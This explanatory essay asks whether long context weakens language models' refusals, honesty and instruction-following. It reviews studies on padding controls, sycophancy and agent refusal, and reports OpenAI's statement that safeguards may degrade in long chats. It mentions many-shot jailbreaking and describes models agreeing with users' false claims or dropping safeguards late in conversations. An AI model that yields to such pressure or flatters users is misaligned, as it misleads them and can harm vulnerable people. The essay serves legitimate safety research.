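# Does sheer context length erode a language model's independence of judgment?

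## What would it mean for length alone to weaken a model's judgment?

A large language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, drawing on all the text it has been given, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has pasted in. The amount of text a model can take in has grown enormously since 2023, and people have begun to worry that models behave worse when given a lot of it. A model might refuse fewer harmful requests, agree more readily with the user, or stop following instructions from the start of the session. It is unclear whether length causes any of these changes or just tends to occur alongside their actual cause.

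The best-known version of this worry comes from OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). The company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that some of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In OpenAI's example, the model rightly suggests a hotline the first time a user brings up suicide, but much later in the same long conversation it gives a reply that its safeguards should have prevented. A wrongful-death lawsuit was in the news that week, in which Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple, allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. An OpenAI spokesperson repeated the point about long interactions to reporters, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

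OpenAI gave no figures and described no controlled comparison, so its statement is good evidence that something goes wrong in long conversations, but poor evidence of what that is. A conversation about suicide that has reached two hundred messages differs from a new one in far more than length. The user has described a situation, and may have argued with the model or persuaded it to talk about the subject in a certain way.

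According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, however, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 percent reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described work on spotting risk that emerges gradually, through subtle or evolving cues. In the hotline example, earlier messages seem to weaken a response that the model would otherwise give. The 2026 work addresses nearly the opposite fault, in which the model makes too little use of a warning in those messages.

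### What a model reads, and how it learned to behave

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words (Google, *Understand and count tokens*). The context length is the number of tokens the model has available when it answers, and the context window is the most it can take. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model*, report that the context window of open-source models grew from 2,000 tokens in April 2023 to 2 million in February 2024. They estimate that 4,000 tokens is about enough for one academic paper, and that a whole detective novel fits in somewhere between 32,000 and 128,000.

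In late 2026, a context window of about a million tokens is ordinary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory, gives the same limits for that model's November successor. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all four of its latest models, including the small, cheap one. Many of Google's Gemini models take a million or more. Google's *Long context* equates a million tokens to eight average-length novels.

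Few conversations come near these limits. Two hundred messages of 100 words each make 20,000 words, or roughly 25,000 to 33,000 tokens, about 3 percent of the largest of these windows. So an exchange like the ones OpenAI described can feel very long to the person in it and still use only a small part of the model's context window. An experiment at 200,000 tokens may therefore not explain what happened in such a chat.

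A model draws on its context through attention. Each time it computes the next token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the tokens with large weights contribute most to the result. The weights sum to one, so a longer text divides the same total among more tokens. The model doesn't have to divide it evenly, though, and may put most of the weight on a few words a long way back.

Length could also matter in itself because of how a model represents each token's position in the sequence. Developers often train a model on inputs of one length and then adjust how it handles positions so that it can take longer ones. Liu and colleagues describe one method, YaRN, that reaches 128,000 tokens after training at 64,000, and another, LongRoPE, that reaches 2 million after training at 256,000. They also distinguish two standards of success. A model may still predict the next token about as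 well as before, which they call weak extrapolation, but do worse on tasks that require it to understand the long text. The context window on a specification sheet is therefore the length of input a model will accept, and is little guide to how the model will behave near that limit.

A model's behaviour comes from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, which produces most of the familiar manners of a chatbot. For example, OpenAI says in its post that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to shift into supportive language. Such a tendency is a trained disposition, and it is stored in the model's weights. These are different from attention weights, which the model computes afresh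 for every token.

As a conversation grows, the model's input changes but its stored weights do not. When OpenAI wrote that safety training "may degrade" as messages accumulate, it cannot have meant that the training is erased, because a new chat starts with all the trained dispositions in place. The open question is which feature of the input at message two hundred weakens the training's effect.

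One possible mechanism is in-context learning, the ability that makes long windows useful. A model learns in context when it picks up a pattern from examples in its input, with no change to its stored weights. Google's guide describes how Gemini, given a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 pairs of translated sentences in its context, learned to translate into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person using the same materials. The guide also reports that hundreds or thousands of examples in the context can match the effect of further training on a task. If so, a long input can act as a small training set, and what the model learns from it may conflict with what it learned in post-training.

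### What counts as independence

"Independence of judgment" means the degree to which a model's trained dispositions hold when the context gives no good reason to depart from them. It doesn't require the model to have convictions. Researchers can measure it in four ways.

Researchers can give the model a fixed set of harmful requests and record its refusal rate, the share it declines. They can have a user assert something false and count how often the model corrects it. They can ask for the model's view on a question, continue the session without giving any good argument against that view, and then ask again. Or they can give the model a standing instruction, such as to answer only in French or play a certain character, and measure how long the model follows it.

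The last of these, following an instruction, belongs here because the model has to stick to the instruction while later text pushes it toward something else, even though doing so is closer to obedience than to independence. Instructions that the user has since withdrawn don't count. There is no reason to expect all four to change together. A model might refuse a request for a weapon design as firmly at 500,000 tokens as at 500, but by then agree too readily with the user about their business plan.

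A model that changes its answer for a good reason has not lost independence. Suppose a model says that a museum opens at nine, and the user pastes in the museum's current notice, which lists ten. The model should switch. If the user only says "no, ten", that is still some evidence, because people often know such things. But the eighth "no, ten" adds almost none, and a model that keeps its answer seven times and changes it on the eighth is responding to something other than evidence. Long conversations contain more good reasons as well as more repetition, so a count of changed answers includes changes caused by either. A cleaner test uses questions with settled answers, or pressure that plainly contains no argument.

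Losing an ability is also different from losing a disposition. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, and added up to 200,000 tokens of text to their inputs. Some of this text was irrelevant padding, such as random tokens, and some was relevant to the task. Models with context windows of one to two million tokens lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks. An agent that fails a harmful task because it has become worse at all tasks has not become more principled. At the same lengths, refusal rates rose for some models and fell for others, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which longer inputs make models more compliant.

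Scoring can hide the same confusion. *LongGuard* (2026) examined guardrails, the separate classifiers that label a model's inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. At 32,000 tokens, four of the classifiers gave answers that the test could not parse between 6.5 and 39.7 percent of the time. When the text was safe, the scoring counted these answers as false alarms, so formatting failures looked like excessive caution.

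Ability and disposition are sometimes hard to separate. A model that can't find an instruction 300,000 tokens back can't follow it, however strong its tendency to follow instructions. Asking the model what its instructions were helps to tell the two problems apart. If it recites them correctly and then ignores them, it has lost the disposition to follow them, whereas failing to recite them points to a retrieval problem.

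### What "longer" can mean

People say that a session is long and mean at least five different things by it:

- More tokens. A user pastes in a 300-page manual and asks one question. The context is huge, and there has been no conversation at all.
- More turns. A user and a model trade two hundred short messages. The token count stays small, but the model has had many occasions to give way, and each of its own earlier replies is now part of the input.
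- Greater distance from an instruction. The developer's rules sit at the top and everything since has pushed them further from the point where the model is writing. Moving the rules to the end removes the distance and leaves the total length as it was. Google's guide recommends something similar for questions, which usually get better answers when they come after a long context.
- A smaller share of relevant text. A 50-token instruction makes up 10 percent of a 500-token input and 0.01 percent of a 500,000-token one.
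- A larger dose of persuasive text. The user has insisted thirty times where before it was three, or has filled the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, an attack known as many-shot jailbreaking.

In a natural conversation, all five tend to grow together. OpenAI's hotline example has more tokens, more turns, a greater distance from the developer's instructions, and very possibly more text that pushes against the safeguards. To find out which factor weakened the model's judgment, researchers have to change one and hold the others constant, because observing such conversations can't separate the factors, however many are observed.

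### Length, dilution or content

There are three competing explanations for why a model's judgment might weaken in a long context. The first is length itself: more tokens change the model's behaviour even when the meaning and the relevant text stay the same. The second is dilution, in which the relevant text makes up a smaller share of the input or gets a smaller share of the model's attention. The third is content, meaning what the added text says or shows.

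Adding neutral text separates the effect of length from the effect of content. For example, someone could take a harmful request of 100 tokens that a model reliably declines and surround it with 99,900 tokens of recipes.

If only the content of the context affects the model's judgment, the model should refuse as often with the recipes as without them, because recipes neither argue for compliance nor demonstrate it. Examples of an obliging assistant should reduce refusals, and by about the same amount with or without the recipes.

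If dilution is at work, the model should refuse less often, because the harmful request has shrunk from all of the input to a thousandth of it and the model is more likely to miss what makes it harmful. Restoring the request's original share of the input should restore the refusal, even at 100,000 tokens. Dilution should also weaken pressure from the user. If recipes are placed between the messages of a user who keeps insisting on a false claim, the insistence makes up less of the input, so the model should, if anything, resist it better. Dilution can weaken a standing instruction because the instruction is in the context. It can't directly weaken a trained habit of correcting falsehoods, but it can make the model more likely to miss the false claim that should trigger that habit.

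If length itself is to blame, behaviour should change when the recipes are added, and should still change when the request keeps its share of the context. But a model working at positions that its training barely covered might refuse less, refuse more, or produce nonsense. Only refusing less fits the idea of weaker judgment, so length could have a real effect without eroding judgment.

If adding neutral text doesn't change a model's behaviour, that counts against both length and dilution, at least up to the length tested. If the behaviour does change, content cannot be the whole explanation, but the cause could still be length, dilution or both. *LongGuard* therefore compares long inputs that surround a piece of unsafe text with harmless filler with long inputs that repeat the unsafe text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varies the length of the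 input and the proportion of harmful text in it. More than one explanation can be true at once, and their relative importance may differ between behaviours such as refusal and flattery.

All this assumes that the recipes are neutral, but a hundred thousand tokens of them are also evidence about the model's situation. The model is probably reading a cookbook, the user probably wants help with cooking, and a request for something dangerous in the middle may be part of the document rather than a message to answer.

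## How can an experiment separate length from content?

Several controls compare a model's behaviour on a short input with its behaviour on a longer version of the same input. They differ in what they add and where they add it. The simplest surrounds the request with recipes. Any added text changes more than the number of tokens, so researchers usually need two or three controls before they can identify the cause.

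### The controls

Neutral padding is ordinary prose that has nothing to do with the task. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, an early study that used it, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that a model could answer only by combining two facts, for example that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. They then lengthened each question from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000 by adding passages from books, or paragraphs from other questions in the set that mentioned none of the same people. Average accuracy across five models fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

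The question and the two facts stayed the same throughout, so the padding must have caused the fall. But the padding did more than add tokens. It also cut the relevant text from nearly all of the input to less than a tenth, often pushed the two facts apart, and gave the model unrelated prose to read. The design also doesn't show whether a model failed to find the facts or failed to combine them. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they left out relevant facts more often as the input grew, which suggests that finding them was part of the problem. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) later checked whether models could find the evidence by asking them, in a separate run, to recite it word for word.

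Padding the context with meaningless text, such as random tokens or lorem ipsum, adds length without adding topics, arguments or examples, but a long stretch of gibberish is itself strange input. Whitespace padding removes the words too, though the model still processes thousands of blank tokens and can attend to them.

Experimenters can mask the padding, which means blocking the model's attention to it. The model then draws on exactly the same text as in the short version, and the only difference is that the question sits thousands of positions further from the evidence. This rules out both distraction and dilution. Masking requires access to the model's inner workings, so outside researchers can do it only with models whose weights are public.

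Repeating the relevant text tests whether dilution matters, because it adds tokens without shrinking that text's share of the prompt. Levy and colleagues also lengthened their questions this way, copying the two key paragraphs over and over. The method works well for factual questions but badly for tests of user pressure, because copying a user's false claim forty times also makes the user much more insistent.

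Another control matches the padding to a real transcript. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared recordings of long programming sessions with filler that had a different meaning but the same number of characters and pattern of turns. They also tried shuffled sessions and real sessions from unrelated work. If those change a model as much as the original does, the cause is something that real work sessions have in common, and the history of one session matters little.

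The last control moves the instruction or request without adding any text, which changes its distance from the answer. *When Refusals Fail* compared padding before the task description with padding after it. For both models in that comparison, performance fell more slowly when the padding came first, so that the task description stayed close to the work. Researchers can also hold distance constant as length grows by keeping the evidence next to the question and putting all the padding before them. But changing the order can also change how the text is interpreted. A rule at the end of a long session can look like a fresh reminder, and a long text after a request can look like a change of subject.

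### Why no padding is free of content

Different kinds of padding have different effects, so length alone can't explain what padding does. Levy and colleagues found that book passages harmed most models more than paragraphs resembling the facts did, although they had expected the book passages to be easier to ignore. In *When Refusals Fail*, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, somewhat worse with encyclopedia articles on the task's subject, worse again with random tokens, which have no meaningful content, and worst with descriptions of other tasks.

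Padding that looks neutral can also set an example for the model. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used 32,000 tokens of unrelated questions and answers on mathematics, science and coding as a control for length. After this padding, models agreed with users' mistaken claims slightly less often. But a long run of technical answers may show the model an assistant that sticks to the facts, so the decrease could be due to the content rather than the length.

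The choice of comparison can affect which explanation a study appears to support. Ding and colleagues scored how closely a model kept to an assistant's usual cautious manner, on a scale from 0 to 3. After real coding sessions, one Claude model scored 0.165 points lower than after the matched filler, and 0.684 points lower than in a fresh chat. If the two comparisons cover similar cases, about three-quarters of the drop from a fresh chat also occurs with meaningless filler. Someone who saw only the larger number might attribute the whole drop to what happened in the session.

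In practice, an experiment can use several kinds of padding. If the effect is about the same size with recipes, novels, gibberish and blank space, it is probably due to length or dilution. How much the effect varies between kinds of padding gives a rough idea of how much their content matters.

### A worked example

Padding alone can't show what happens when a conversation is both long and persuasive. Researchers need four conditions to test that. The numbers in this example are invented.

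Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 test questions, each ending with a user's false claim, and count how often the model agrees with the claim. The conversation before the claim is either short (1,000 tokens) or long (50,000 tokens). The neutral version contains only recipes. The persuasive version also contains five messages in which the user insists on the claim without giving any reason. These five messages are the same at both lengths, and the long conversation just has more recipes around them.

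| Rate of sycophancy | Neutral | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 20% |
| Long | 11% | 32% |

Someone who compares only an ordinary short chat with a long, insistent one sees a rise from 10 to 32 percent, a raw gap of 22 points. The other two cells make it possible to divide that gap:

- Length alone adds 11 − 10 = 1 point.
- Persuasive content alone adds 20 − 10 = 10 points.
- The remaining 22 − 1 − 10 = 11 points are the interaction, which appears only when the conversation is both long and persuasive.

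Those 11 points can't be assigned to either cause alone, because the split depends on which cause comes first. If the conversation first grows long and then turns persuasive, length adds 1 point and persuasion adds 21. If it first turns persuasive and then grows long, persuasion adds 10 and length adds 12. The 11 points go to whichever cause comes second, and nothing in the data favours either order. Removing either cause removes all 11. Splitting them evenly would be a bookkeeping convention and wouldn't reveal anything about the model.

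For this model, length adds only 1 point in a neutral conversation but 12 points when the user is insistent. A paper that tests only neutral padding will miss the larger effect, which is the one a company worried about long, difficult conversations needs to know.

The two persuasive conditions have to contain the same five messages. If the long version contained 250 of them, the extra pressure would raise the value in the bottom-right cell, and the calculation would count the effect of added persuasion as an effect of length.

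Interactions can also be negative, for example if dilution weakens the user's pressure. In a similar case, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting unrelated text between a description of the user and the user's question reduced the description's effect on the model.

How much an interaction shows depends partly on whether the separate effects are added or multiplied. If the four results had been 10, 20, 20 and 40 percent, subtraction would give an interaction of 10 points, even though length and persuasion would each have doubled the rate. The choice makes little difference in the invented example, because multiplying the separate effects predicts 22 percent in the last cell, far below the 32 percent given there.

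The interaction is also noisy because it combines four measurements, each with its own error. With 1,000 separate questions per cell, its 95 percent margin of error is about 5 points, so an 11-point interaction stands out clearly. With 100 per cell, the margin is about 15 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance.

### Fixed transcripts and live dialogues

Researchers also have to choose who writes the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote theirs in advance. They gave each of 14 models the same context followed by one test message, and each model produced one answer. Two answers to the same message therefore differ only because of the context or the model, so researchers can compare them message by message. This pairing also removes much of the noise, because some messages elicit agreement far more than others.

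Ding and colleagues did something similar with real sessions. They copied a session at a given point, asked the copy a question, and then discarded the copy, so that a question asked at step 100 could not influence the answer at step 1,000.

The drawback of a fixed transcript is that it contains replies the tested model might never have given. In *ContextEcho*'s main comparison, 23 models from ten organisations continued a session that a Claude model had produced. The comparison therefore showed how models respond to another model's manner, but it did not test whether they would drift in the same way when continuing from their own replies.

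In a live dialogue, a model's replies can change the rest of the conversation. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, uses ten-turn conversations that alternate between a simulated user and the model under test. If the model makes a small concession on its second turn, that concession is part of its input on every later turn, and the simulated user may respond by pressing harder. Two models that began with the same message may therefore be having quite different conversations by the tenth turn.

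Live dialogue is closer to ordinary use, but it makes the cause much harder to identify. A model that gives way late in a conversation might be responding to length, to the user, or to its own earlier concessions, which partly result from the tendency being measured. The amount of text also varies, because talkative models fill their context faster. An experiment could combine both methods by recording live dialogues and replaying each one as fixed text, with the model's early concessions edited out. If the model then holds firm at the same length, its earlier replies contributed much to its giving way in the live dialogue.

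### What can pass for a length effect

Even a well-designed comparison can go wrong in scoring, for instance if researchers mistake a loss of ability for a change in disposition. Levy and colleagues found that models given longer inputs more often replied that the text did not contain enough information, although it always did. In a study of harmful requests, researchers could easily count such a reply as a refusal.

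Levy and colleagues also found that some models increasingly favoured the answer "false" as inputs grew longer. If every user claim in a sycophancy test were false, a model with this bias would seem to grow more independent with length, when it had merely stopped distinguishing true from false. Levy and colleagues could detect the bias because half their questions had the answer "true", so sycophancy tests need true claims as well.

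For agents, the equivalent check is a set of harmless tasks. *When Refusals Fail* reports that with 200,000 tokens of random padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused harmful tasks much more often, but its score on harmless tasks also fell from 80 to 40 percent. The paper suggests that something other than safety training may have triggered some of the refusals, so the increase may not mean that the model became more cautious.

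An experiment can miss a real effect when a model's starting rate is already close to its minimum or maximum. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, the rate of inappropriate agreement without any added context ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent across models. The lower figure is about six of the 3,298 test messages, so no context could have reduced it noticeably. In *When Refusals Fail*, GPT-5 refused so often from the start that a further increase would have been hard to see.

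A finer scale can detect sycophancy that a pass-or-fail measure misses. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited eight variants of Google's Gemini models with 350 prompts meant to elicit flattery or agreement. In one category, users sought approval for something unethical they had already done. On a pass-or-fail measure based on refusal, the models passed every time, even without special instructions. On a sycophancy scale from 1 (none) to 5, the same category averaged 1.81, so there was still room for improvement.

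Most of these scores come from other language models acting as judges, and judges disagree. Keough compared four of them on 1,200 answers. They usually gave identical scores, but on moderately sycophantic answers the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 1.66 points, against 0.14 on clean ones. If a long context turns clear answers into borderline ones, their scores will therefore depend more on the choice of judge. In *ContextEcho*, five judges scored the same kind of comparison, and the average gap between real sessions and filler ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 depending on the judge. Some judges' scores showed drift, while at least one judge's showed the opposite.

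Context length can also affect the judge. A judge that reads a whole 100,000-token conversation may grade less accurately than one that reads a short exchange, in which case its error will grow with the variable under study. Ding and colleagues avoided this by showing the judge only the question and the answer, without revealing which context came before them.

Answer length is a separate problem from context length. In the Gemini audit, Keough compared answer length with sycophancy score using Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. Across the 1,200 answers, the relation was weak, with a rho of 0.178. It was much stronger in two categories, at 0.548 for prompts in which the user claimed authority in support of a false statement and 0.510 for requests to help with something unethical.

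Judges may give longer answers higher sycophancy scores whatever they contain, or longer answers may contain more flattery, since praise takes words. The audit did not control for answer length, so it can't separate these explanations. Keough points to one category that counts against a pure judging error. When users demanded praise for their own abilities, longer answers tended to score slightly lower (rho = −0.163), because the most sycophantic answers were short and gushing.

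This would be harmless in a study of context length if models wrote equally long answers in every condition. But *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote up to 74 percent fewer tokens of reasoning on the same problems when the context was long or contained other material. That figure covers the reasoning a model writes before its answer, the length of which may matter less for sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, found only a weak relation between reasoning length and sycophantic answers, and its direction varied by model.

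The simplest way to control for answer length is to fix the form of the answer in advance, for instance by asking for a verdict and one sentence of explanation. Correcting for length afterwards is riskier. If a long context makes a model flatter people at greater length, the correction would remove part of the effect the researchers set out to measure.

### When a study finds no difference

A study that finds no significant change with length may have been too small to detect one, so it doesn't show that length has no effect. In the invented example, a rise from 10 to 11 percent with 100 questions per cell is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 9.

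To support a claim of no effect, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would treat as negligible. They should choose it before they see the results. They can claim equivalence if the whole range of plausible values falls inside the margin. Suppose the margin is 3 points. With 1,000 questions per cell, the plausible range for the length effect runs from −1.7 to 3.7 points, which extends past the margin. With 2,000, it runs from about −0.9 to 2.9, which just fits.

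Ding and colleagues used this method to study compaction, the replacement of older parts of a session with a summary. They set a margin of 0.08 points on their 3-point scale. Across 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03, with a plausible range from −0.074 to 0.019. That range is within the margin, so they could conclude that compaction had no meaningful effect on average, at least according to their main judge.

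A null result also applies only to the lengths tested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only two conditions, no added context and 32,000 tokens. In *When Refusals Fail*, xAI's Grok 4 Fast declined most sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so an experiment that stopped at 50,000 would have missed that drop. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose up to 200,000 tokens but was lower again at 800,000. A study that tested only the two ends of such a curve could find almost no difference and miss the rise in the middle.

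## Does length alone harm performance when nothing distracts the model?

Researchers studied whether models could use long inputs before they studied whether long inputs weaken a model's judgment. The first question bears on the second because a model that has lost track of what it read can appear to have abandoned its principles. For about two years, the usual explanation for poor results on long inputs was that models failed to find the relevant text. In October 2025, Du and colleagues challenged that explanation with an experiment in which models could usually find the text but still gave worse answers.

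### Why researchers first blamed retrieval

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question along with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3 percent of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1 percent when given no passages and forced to rely on memory. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

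In a second task, which used meaningless text, models received up to 300 pairs of random codes and had to return the partner of one of them. Several models still failed when the pair was in the middle, which suggests that they had trouble finding it. But trouble finding information may not fully explain the errors on the Wikipedia questions. When the researchers put the question both before and after the material, models became nearly perfect at looking up codes, but the pattern on the Wikipedia questions hardly changed. The wrong passages in the Wikipedia task were the ones a search system had ranked as most relevant, so they may have misled the models as well as hidden the answer.

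When *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) was published, developers mostly advertised long windows with "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text. *RULER* showed that a model can pass this test and still do badly on other tasks at the same length. Its 13 tasks included tracing a chain of variables (X2 equals X1, X3 equals X2) and naming the most common words in a list. Almost all of the 17 models tested were close to perfect on the plain needle test, but almost all got much worse on the full set as the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Every model had an advertised window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half reached the pass mark at 32,000. The pass mark was modest. It was the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 4,000 tokens.

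NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, made the needle harder to find by removing words it shared with the question. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence places Yuki next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. A model can't search for "Dresden", so it has to know where the opera house is and make the connection while reading. Small open models still do poorly on this task. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 36.7 percent at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 percent at 32,000. Adjusting how the model encodes position raised those scores to 56.5 and 29.1, but the score still fell by about half between the two lengths.

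In all of these tests, a model has to find information before it can use it, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. Failed retrieval was the obvious explanation, and some researchers still defend it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (October 2026) extends NoLiMa to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentences that support their answers. Citations help separate the two steps, because a model that cites the right sentence but still answers wrongly has found the evidence and misused it.

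### An experiment that tests retrieval separately

Du and colleagues tried to make retrieval as easy as possible. They put each problem's evidence (the information needed to solve it) first, the question last, and up to 30,000 tokens of padding in between. They ran the full set of experiments on two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts 128,000 tokens, and Mistral 7B v0.3, which accepts 32,000.

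The problems were of four kinds. In the simplest, the evidence was a list of 50 variables with their values, and the model had to add three of them. The others were school mathematics problems (with worked reasoning included in the evidence), multiple-choice exam questions, and short programming tasks, all from standard test sets that models usually handle well when the input is short.

A separate recitation test measured retrieval, and any deviation from the wording of the evidence or the question counted as a failure. This is much stricter than a needle test, and it uses the same text the model needs for the problem.

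With Paul Graham's essays as padding, Llama could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, as many as with no padding. But its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2 to 39 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so Llama lost nearly two-thirds of its advantage over chance.

In one of the paper's examples of such a failure, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and the model must find x3, which is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later, it concluded that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't answer.

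Essays can distract a model, so the researchers repeated the test with whitespace and then with masked padding. In a fourth version, they moved the whitespace to the front so that the evidence came directly before the question. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy at 30,000 tokens of padding and, for the essay condition, the change in exact recitation.

| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays: recitation | Essays: accuracy | Whitespace | Masked padding | Whitespace first, evidence beside question |
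|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96% | −17 | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| Llama, mathematics | 88% | −10 | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 63% | 0 | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| Llama, programming | 57% | −11 | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |
| Mistral, sums | 68% | −1 | −66 | −28 | −34 | −17 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 71% | −11 | −34 | −30 | −15 | −8 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 54% | −29 | −20 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
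| Mistral, programming | 35% | +10 | −35 | −11 | −8 | −10 |

Every accuracy figure fell. The paper's summary gives the range as 13.9 to 85 percent, but these are percentage points, and the smallest drop with essays at full length was 12.3. Much of the loss appeared before full length. With 7,500 tokens of essays, Llama's accuracy on the sums had already fallen 59 points from 96 percent.

The essays lowered scores more than whitespace did in every row, so content matters even when it is irrelevant to the task. But whitespace, which contains no argument or topic, still lowered scores by an average of 27 points for Llama and 21 for Mistral.

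The masked condition is the most surprising, because it differs from the short version only in the distance between the evidence and the question. Llama still lost 50 points on the sums and the programming tasks. Du and colleagues connect this to training, in which models see some distances between tokens much more often than others.

Putting the evidence beside the question does the reverse. It removes the distance but leaves 30,000 blank tokens that the model can attend to. The average drop was then 16 points for Llama and 11 for Mistral, a little over half of what the same whitespace cost when it separated the evidence from the question. Distance seems to account for some of the harm, and the presence of extra tokens for the rest. (Whether extra tokens do harm by drawing attention away from the relevant text is a separate question.)

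None of the conditions removes both at once, and doing so would be of little use with these two models. They encode position through the distance between tokens, so masked padding placed before everything else would leave the calculation unchanged, apart from rounding. Length alone can affect such a model only by pushing relevant tokens apart or by giving it more tokens to attend to.

### How well the finding holds up

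The word "perfect" in the paper's title fits some of the results better than others. Llama's accuracy in mathematics fell by 12 points while its recitation fell by 10, so failed retrieval might explain nearly all of the loss. Mistral's recitation of the multiple-choice problems fell by more than its accuracy did. The argument rests on the cases where recitation held up, namely Llama on multiple choice and Mistral on sums and programming. Those cases are strong, although 30,000 tokens is close to Mistral's context limit, and models often perform poorly near their limit.

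Reciting a text is also different from using it. To copy a problem, a model only has to find each next word. On the multiple-choice questions, the model had to reply with only the number of the right option, so it had to take in the whole problem at once, without writing out any steps. It may have been able to access the whole text but failed to use all of it, which could be called a subtler failure of retrieval. The x2 example is harder to explain this way, since the model had already written the value down.

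Evidence at the start may also be harder to use than the researchers assumed. They put it there because *Lost in the Middle* had found that the beginning was one of the best positions. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favoured the most recent text, and that in long inputs they often recalled facts from the start less well than those from the middle. But accuracy also fell in the version with the evidence beside the question, which largely answers this objection.

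The individual numbers are rough. The researchers ran each experiment once, and all the scores on the sums are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 problems. With masked padding, Llama's loss on the sums was 35 points at 7,500 tokens, 24 at 15,000, 70 at 26,250 and 50 at 30,000, although one would expect the loss to grow steadily with length. Mistral's score in mathematics with no padding was 70.6 percent in one experiment and 64.2 in another, although the input should have been the same. That 6.4-point gap is almost as large as the 8 points Mistral lost on those problems when the evidence was next to the question. The reporting also contains slips. For example, the text gives Llama's loss on programming with whitespace as 19.4 points, while the detailed results give 31.7.

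If length had no effect, none of this could plausibly explain why performance fell in 32 cases out of 32. But the study can't establish whether the effect is large in better models.

Du and colleagues tested three commercial models with whitespace between the evidence and the question, and the losses were mostly small. At 30,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right. GPT-4o lost 1 point on multiple choice, 3 on programming and 7 on mathematics. Gemini lost 4 points on multiple choice and 2 on programming, but gained 6 on mathematics. Across the four tasks, GPT-4o lost about 3 points on average and Gemini practically nothing. The results for the third model, a version of Claude, are unusable because two of its four rows are identical and the table and text name different versions.

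The researchers didn't run the recitation test on the commercial models, because these sometimes refused to recite evidence from a long input. They also didn't test those models with essays or masking. So only results from two small models released in 2024 support the claim that accuracy falls despite intact retrieval. For the commercial models, they found that adding 30,000 blank tokens usually hurt performance slightly.

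A chat of two hundred messages, like the ones that first raised this concern, is about that long. If other commercial models behave like GPT-4o, length alone would lower their accuracy by a few points, which is a small effect compared with a failure to maintain safeguards.

### Where long-context accuracy stands in 2026

The best models of 2026 have nearly solved retrieval. In the MRCR test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a specified one. OpenAI reports that with eight such requests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100 percent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on inputs of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent.

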